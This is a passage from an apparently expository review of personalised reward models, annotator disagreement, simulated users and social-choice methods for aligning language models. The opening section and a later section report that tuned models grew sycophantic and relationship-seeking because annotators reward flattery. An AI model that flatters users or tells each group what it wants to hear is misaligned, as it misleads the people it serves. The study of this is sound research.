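| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | About 0 | About 0 |

By this estimate, sycophancy and relationship-seeking together added about 1.8 points, slightly more than the whole difference between the personal and pooled models. Conditioning on the annotator doesn't prevent sycophancy if most people reward flattery, because each person's choices then train the model to flatter. The analysis combined the two tuned models, so it doesn't show whether personal tuning made the problem better or worse. The experiment also measured what people liked within a session, not whether the model was good for them over months.

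Participants also rated how acceptable it would be for a model to use different kinds of personal information. Written instructions and ratings of the model's answers averaged 74 out of 100. Information used without asking for their preferences, such as demographics, chat history or facial expressions, averaged 53.

### Can simulated users replace the participants?

Many experiments on personal reward models use simulated people, so Kirk and colleagues repeated theirs with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographics, stated preferences and self-described values. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and then ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking them. The human baseline compares participants' explicit rankings with the order implied by their ratings.

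| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant | Rank correlation with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

On average, the simulated users' rankings closely matched the human ones. But when given the real conversations, GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the personal one, the opposite of the human ranking on the comparison that matters most here. Simulation may therefore be adequate for finding out which model people like on average, but miss the individual differences that a personal model is meant to learn.

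Some of the errors were unrelated to preferences. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best in 45% of cases and the one listed last in 7%. Humans did so in 24% and 29% of cases. The simulated users also talked more about general policy questions, such as universal basic income, and avoided subjects such as abortion that real participants raised. They were more flattering than real users. When a human became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, the model tended to become less so. GPT-4o is now an old model, and more elaborate simulations may do better.

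### Models tuned on different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned models on the ratings of demographic groups instead of individuals. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. Because the responses were assigned at random, differences between groups can't be due to one group choosing different prompts.

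The headline result is that men's odds of rating a response as toxic were 18% lower than women's. The table converts the main differences into percentages, assuming that 40% of the comparison group agreed with the description.

| Group and comparison group | Description | Odds ratio | Share of the group that would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
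| Black participants, compared with White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |

A general habit of giving high or low ratings doesn't explain these gaps, because men gave lower ratings for only two of the five qualities, toxicity and stereotypical bias, and Black participants gave higher ratings only for emotional awareness and sensitivity. But men could set a higher threshold for calling something toxic while ranking the responses as women do, or the groups could understand "emotionally aware" differently. Testing for either difference would need more than five responses per person. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot about toxicity (α between 0.33 and 0.44), so a group's average describes many of its members poorly.

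Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those tuned on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. So the choice of raters does affect behaviour, but tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings had a much larger effect, reducing toxicity by 0.242.

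The results for emotional awareness are hard to interpret. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original responses, but the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. A group that rates most responses highly may provide fewer clear contrasts to learn from, even if it prefers the same responses. Or GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more like liberal and White raters do, in which case a model could match Black participants' preferences well and still score low.

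Having members of both groups judge both models would help. If each group preferred the model tuned on its own ratings, the groups would seem to want different things, or at least to read the question differently. If both preferred the same model, one group's ratings probably just gave a better training signal.

### Is a less toxic model a more faithful one?

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity.

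| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but averaging, which also hides the disagreement, did nearly as well as keeping every rating. None of these methods identifies the annotator to the model, so the experiment compares forms of pooling and does not test conditioning on the annotator.

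Majority voting is especially crude with this data. Each response had about three raters and five possible ratings, so if ratings were spread evenly over the scale, all three raters would differ 48% of the time and voting would pick one of their ratings at random. That may be why it did little better than using one person's rating. Averaging keeps information about strength that voting loses, and keeping every rating also supplies more training pairs. The unanimous set was small because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses. Attributing the 53% to disagreement itself would require a comparison on equal amounts of data.

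Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the model of the raters is more accurate. A developer could label a response toxic whenever a single rater objected, which might reduce toxicity further while overruling most raters. Testing accuracy would mean comparing the share of people who object to a response with the share the model predicts, separately for each group.

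## Should every real difference in values be modelled?

If two groups of annotators judge the same responses, understand the question the same way and answer consistently, but still disagree, the best explanation is a difference in values. The developer then has to decide whether the language model should act on that difference. More labels can't settle this, because they only show what each group prefers.

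### The case for representing the difference

One argument for modelling differences in values is that averaging hides minority views. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal. On 43% of the contested test posts, the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. A classifier trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they didn't. Yet when it misclassified a post at the boundary between hateful and offensive, its confidence averaged 71%, so someone relying on it wouldn't know that people had disagreed.

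Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, however. A forum must either remove a post or leave it up, so any threshold for removal will overrule someone. Modelling the minority's values lets a developer see who is overruled, but it doesn't show that the decision should follow those values.

Another argument is that deciding what counts as noise is itself a value judgement. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether someone could abuse "corrections" for human error to remove inconvenient feedback. This could easily happen with HateXplain, whose annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two of them disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlights overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases. They had often relied on much the same evidence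 but judged it differently, so a developer who dismissed the minority label as careless would often be wrong.

This is a good reason to keep dissenting labels and explain any exclusions. It is a weaker reason to act on every such label, since a developer can record a preference accurately and openly refuse to act on it.

### Facts, prejudice, safety and flattery

The case for a common standard is strongest where people disagree about facts. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want every model to meet a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, but would otherwise allow different conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. They note that the typical person in a rich country underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. If annotators prefer answers that fit their guesses, a reward conditioned on the annotator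 could favour answers that give each group a different vaccination rate.

But some disagreements that look factual come from different readings of the question. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A reward that accepts only one date would penalise a reasonable reading. Explaining both dates avoids this and requires no information about the user.

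Prejudice raises a different problem because it concerns how the model treats people other than the annotator. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the preferences people express during training from what is good for them and from what they would favour all things considered. It treats expressed preferences as information, not as what ultimately matters. On this view, an annotator's dislike of a minority is information about the annotator and does not justify treating the minority worse.

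*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a formal limit on how much one person's preferences may harm others. For each person n, the average welfare of everyone else may fall by at most a tolerance b_n below a reference level. This protects small minorities poorly. Suppose that indulging a prejudice gives 90 people a gain of 1 each and 10 people a loss of 5 each. For any one of the 90, the average change for the other 99 people is (89 − 50)/99, or about +0.39, so the limit doesn't prevent it. The paper also describes a floor on each person's own welfare, which would protect the 10 if the largest loss it allowed were less than 5. Either rule has to include the people harmed, even if they never labelled anything.

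The objection to this argument is that people also disagree about what counts as prejudice. Prejudice is easiest to identify when an answer gets worse only because the ethnicity of the person in the text has changed, and much harder to identify when annotators disagree about whether a joke is hateful.

Some groups may also prefer answers that a developer considers unsafe. Adding a shared safety score to each group's reward may not prevent such answers. Suppose an unsafe answer gets −3 for safety and +5 from one group's reward, while a safe answer gets 0 for both. The unsafe answer's total is higher by 2, and with the earlier tuning penalty of τ = 0.1, tuning multiplies its odds over the safe one by nearly 500 million. A constraint avoids this by excluding unsafe answers before comparing the rest. Kazeev and Phan treat their floor as a constraint and don't trade it off against usefulness.

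Someone still has to decide what the minimum standard is. Kazeev and Phan would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial, and they admit that how strictly to enforce honesty is partly a practical compromise. Factual accuracy is easier to defend as a minimum standard because a developer can test it without asking who approves of the response.

The last argument is that a model may flatter everyone if it tells each group what that group prefers. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, separates agreement with a user's factual errors from agreement with exaggerated claims about values. A reward that conditions on the annotator could encourage both. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

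The evidence comes mostly from giving models information about users, not from training personal rewards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that user profiles matched to the test questions increased inappropriate agreement, though the users were synthetic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked stored user profiles to more agreement, but not in every model. It points out that a model can personalise without being sycophantic, for instance by recognising a user's political views while introducing others. Similarly, a developer could let the reward for tone and level of detail vary by annotator, but not the reward for factual accuracy.

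### Does conditioning on a group stereotype its members?

Conditioning on groups has two further problems, stereotyping and the need for sensitive data. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested AI judges that rated texts after receiving a demographic profile. For models tuned to follow instructions, the profile brought ratings closer to the judgements of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. The judges tended to rate texts as more offensive when any group was named, whether or not its members found them more offensive. For models without this tuning, profiles brought ratings closer to the judgements of nearly every group.

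A reward head fitted to a group's own labels doesn't have to guess in this way, but it still applies the group's average to every member. In Ali and colleagues' study of toxicity ratings, members of the same group disagreed substantially. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) concludes that demographic labels are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, not for assuming that a group has one viewpoint. For example, a developer can check whether a model serves older users badly without making the reward depend on age.

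Even an audit needs sensitive data. Ali and colleagues asked participants for their gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation. In a small study, one such trait can identify a person. Chua and colleagues had 20 participants, and some of the older age bands contained only one person. Conditioning on past choices avoids asking for these traits, but choices about religion or abortion can still reveal them.

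Muhumuza and colleagues want members of targeted communities to help judge hate speech, but they warn that the work exposes these annotators to repeated slurs and threats. They recommend fair pay, voluntary participation and mental health support. They also warn against assuming that a few recruits speak for a whole community.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "representing" a disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents favour a broad expansion, 30% an expansion with exemptions and 20% no change.

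| Kind of pluralism | What the language model does | What the reward has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all three positions | Whether one answer covers the reasonable views |
| Steerable | Argues from a chosen view, such as priority for people with limited mobility | How well the answer fits that view |
| Distributional | Gives the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | How common each position is |

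Overton pluralism is named after the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Choices between answers that each take a single position are poor training data for it, because they show which position people prefer, not whether an answer has left one out. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains one model to give several perspectives, instead of combining the outputs of separate models. Sorensen and colleagues warn that including unreasonable views can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has.

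Steerable pluralism needs a reward r(x, y, a), where a is the requested view. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models among the methods for it. But the user can choose the view openly, so the developer doesn't have to infer it from the user's identity. The developer still has to decide which views to allow.

Distributional pluralism conflicts with ordinary tuning, which can turn a split vote, like the earlier 60/40 example, into a model that nearly always gives the majority's response. Sorensen and colleagues found a similar narrowing in models available in 2024. After tuning, the distance between Gemma 7B's answers and those of Americans in an opinion survey rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions.

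A model can also match a population's overall distribution and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swapped the two groups' rates would still match the overall figure of 50%. Matching how often people hold a view is also a poor way to give advice, since a model that copied a common medical misconception would repeat it to some of its users.

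### Recording disagreement and acting on it

A reward model that gives one score to everyone has to combine their preferences somehow. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the method openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They show how much the method matters with 23 voters and three options:

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
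|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Borda count, the rule that pooled reward models implicitly follow, picks C. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and then picks A, which beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the head-to-head results. A beats B, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Because these results form a cycle, the rule drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and picks B.

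These results come from the same preferences, combined by different rules. Arrow's theorem, a founding result of social choice theory, shows that no way of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable requirements without making one voter a dictator. Developers therefore can't rely on the theory to choose a rule for them, but they can use it to see which requirements each rule fails to meet.

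One of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals separates learning what people prefer from combining their preferences. A reward model ψ first predicts how a person with features f would rate a response. A chosen function W then combines the predictions for N people who represent everyone affected:

R(x, y) = W(ψ(x, y, f₁), …, ψ(x, y, f_N))

ψ takes the annotator as an input, but the final reward R does not. A developer can therefore condition on annotators to record their disagreement and still give everyone the same score. The weights no longer depend on who labelled the most data.

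Choosing W, the function that combines people's ratings, is a separate decision. Suppose four people rate response A 9 and a fifth rates it 1, while all five rate B 6. A has the higher average (7.4 to 6). B has the higher geometric mean (6 to 5.8), which penalises inequality, and the higher minimum (6 to 1), which counts only the worst-off person. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of functions that includes all three. These comparisons need ratings on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry rewards don't provide.

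The choice of W also affects whether people answer honestly. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. The first annotator can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0 instead of 3. The median stays at 6.

Disagreement can easily be lost after it has been recorded. Muhumuza and colleagues used a separate head for each of 106 annotators, then averaged the heads' predictions. On contested posts, about 70% of predictions matched the majority label, both for this model and for the classifier trained on majority votes. The heads may have learned minority views, but averaging merged those views with the majority's.

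### Personalise first, vote afterwards

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, turns this separation into a working procedure:

1. Fit a few shared rewards and a set of personal weights for each annotator, as LoRe does, but allow negative weights.
2. For each prompt, have a language model write several candidate answers. A "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the answer that the user sees.
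3. As values change, collect a few comparisons from new people, fit only their weights, and add them to the pool of jurors.

Rankings solve the problem of personal rewards having different scales, since multiplying all of someone's weights by 10 doesn't change their ballot. But they also discard information about how much an answer matters to that person.

Freedman prefers instant runoff, partly because language models often produce near-copies of the same answer. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate how near-copies can split a vote with a group in which 52% want Chinese food and 48% want Indian. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors count as separate options and split its votes evenly, the Indian restaurant gets the most first-choice votes. Instant runoff transfers the votes from one floor to the other, so the Chinese restaurant wins.

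Freedman tested the procedure on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-written weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. The table shows which numbered answer to a question about gender equality won most often in 200 random draws of each 30-member jury. Plurality counts first-place rankings, and Copeland counts head-to-head wins.

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
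|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Across three questions, juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but the mixed jury did so in only one of three. The voting rule therefore mattered most for the mixed jury, whose members' values differed most. On gender equality, the two rules that rely on first-place votes chose the 16th-century jurors' favourite, probably because those jurors agreed much more than the others did.

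The experiment shows how the procedure works but doesn't test how well it would represent real people. Freedman supplied the six shared rewards instead of learning them from choices. With real data, the personal weights may contain little information. Removing the personal terms made no difference to accuracy on Community Alignment, so jurors fitted to that data in the same way might cast nearly identical ballots.

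Freedman also bounds the error that older jurors can add when a population's values change. If values move by at most δ between rounds of data collection and the jury includes people from the last ω rounds, older jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. Small samples and badly estimated weights add further error. But representing a population's current values closely is only good if those values are acceptable. A prejudiced jury can elect a prejudiced answer, so a developer who wants a shared minimum standard has to remove unacceptable answers before the vote.

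### When several answers are acceptable

People with different favourites would sometimes accept the same answer. Suppose half the annotators like A best and half like B best, but all of them would accept C. Asking only for favourites makes the two groups look irreconcilable, even though C could serve both.

Chua and colleagues looked for such cases in Malaysia. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority, and on 21.5%, at least two were acceptable to all three people. For a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three accepted a practical answer about corporate communication, and two also accepted one that discussed national identity.

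The 79% figure alone doesn't show that participants agreed about particular responses. They accepted 65% of all responses. If they had ticked "acceptable" at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, and 18% would have had two or more with unanimous support. The participants probably weren't ticking at random, since they gave written reasons.

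The study does show that a single winner can be misleading. The first response won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, yet a majority supported them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. Part of the first response's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no unique winner.

A developer could ask annotators whether each response is acceptable as well as which they prefer, and condition the reward model on the annotator only where no response is acceptable to both groups. However, choosing the most widely accepted response risks favouring bland answers with broad but lukewarm support. Halpern and colleagues' survey repeats this classic criticism of Borda count.

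### Keeping a taste in tone, removing a prejudice

A developer doesn't have to accept or reject a group's preferences as a whole. Suppose a letting agent asks a language model which of two applicants should get a flat. Annotators in group 1 like blunt answers. Those in group 2 like gentle ones, and also prefer answers that disfavour applicants from an ethnic minority. Their rewards are:

- Group 1: 2 × applicant's record + bluntness
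- Group 2: 2 × applicant's record − bluntness − 1.5 if the recommended applicant belongs to the minority

The minority applicant has a record of 1 and the other applicant has a record of 0.5. A blunt answer scores 1 for bluntness and a gentle answer scores 0. The developer can remove the ethnicity term and keep the other terms.

| Chance of preferring | Group 1 | Group 2, as recorded | Group 2, ethnicity term removed |
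|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger, minority applicant | 73% | 38% | 73% |
| The blunt version of the same answer | 73% | 27% | 27% |

The requirement is that, for every annotator a,

r(x(z), y(z), a) = r(x(z′), y(z′), a)

where z and z′ are different ethnicities for the person in the text, with all else the same. This compares two texts for one annotator, so it allows the reward to differ between annotators. It also rules out a subtler prejudice, such as liking a gentle tone only when the applicant belongs to the majority, because swapping the ethnicity would then change the reward.

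To train such a model, a developer could copy the training pairs with the ethnicity swapped and penalise any change in each annotator's reward. The earlier experiment with demographic words in HH-RLHF also penalised dependence on the people mentioned in the text, but it didn't condition on annotators. Deleting words for ethnicity would not be enough, because the model could learn the same prejudice from names or neighbourhoods. The developer also has to limit the penalty to cases where ethnicity shouldn't matter, since an answer about which religious holidays a family celebrates may depend on it.

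The corrected model will predict group 2's choices less accurately, since it gives a 73% chance to an answer they choose 38% of the time. A developer who selects reward models by accuracy on held-out choices would therefore choose the uncorrected model and restore the prejudice. One solution is to keep the uncorrected model as a record of what annotators prefer and tune the language model only with the corrected one.
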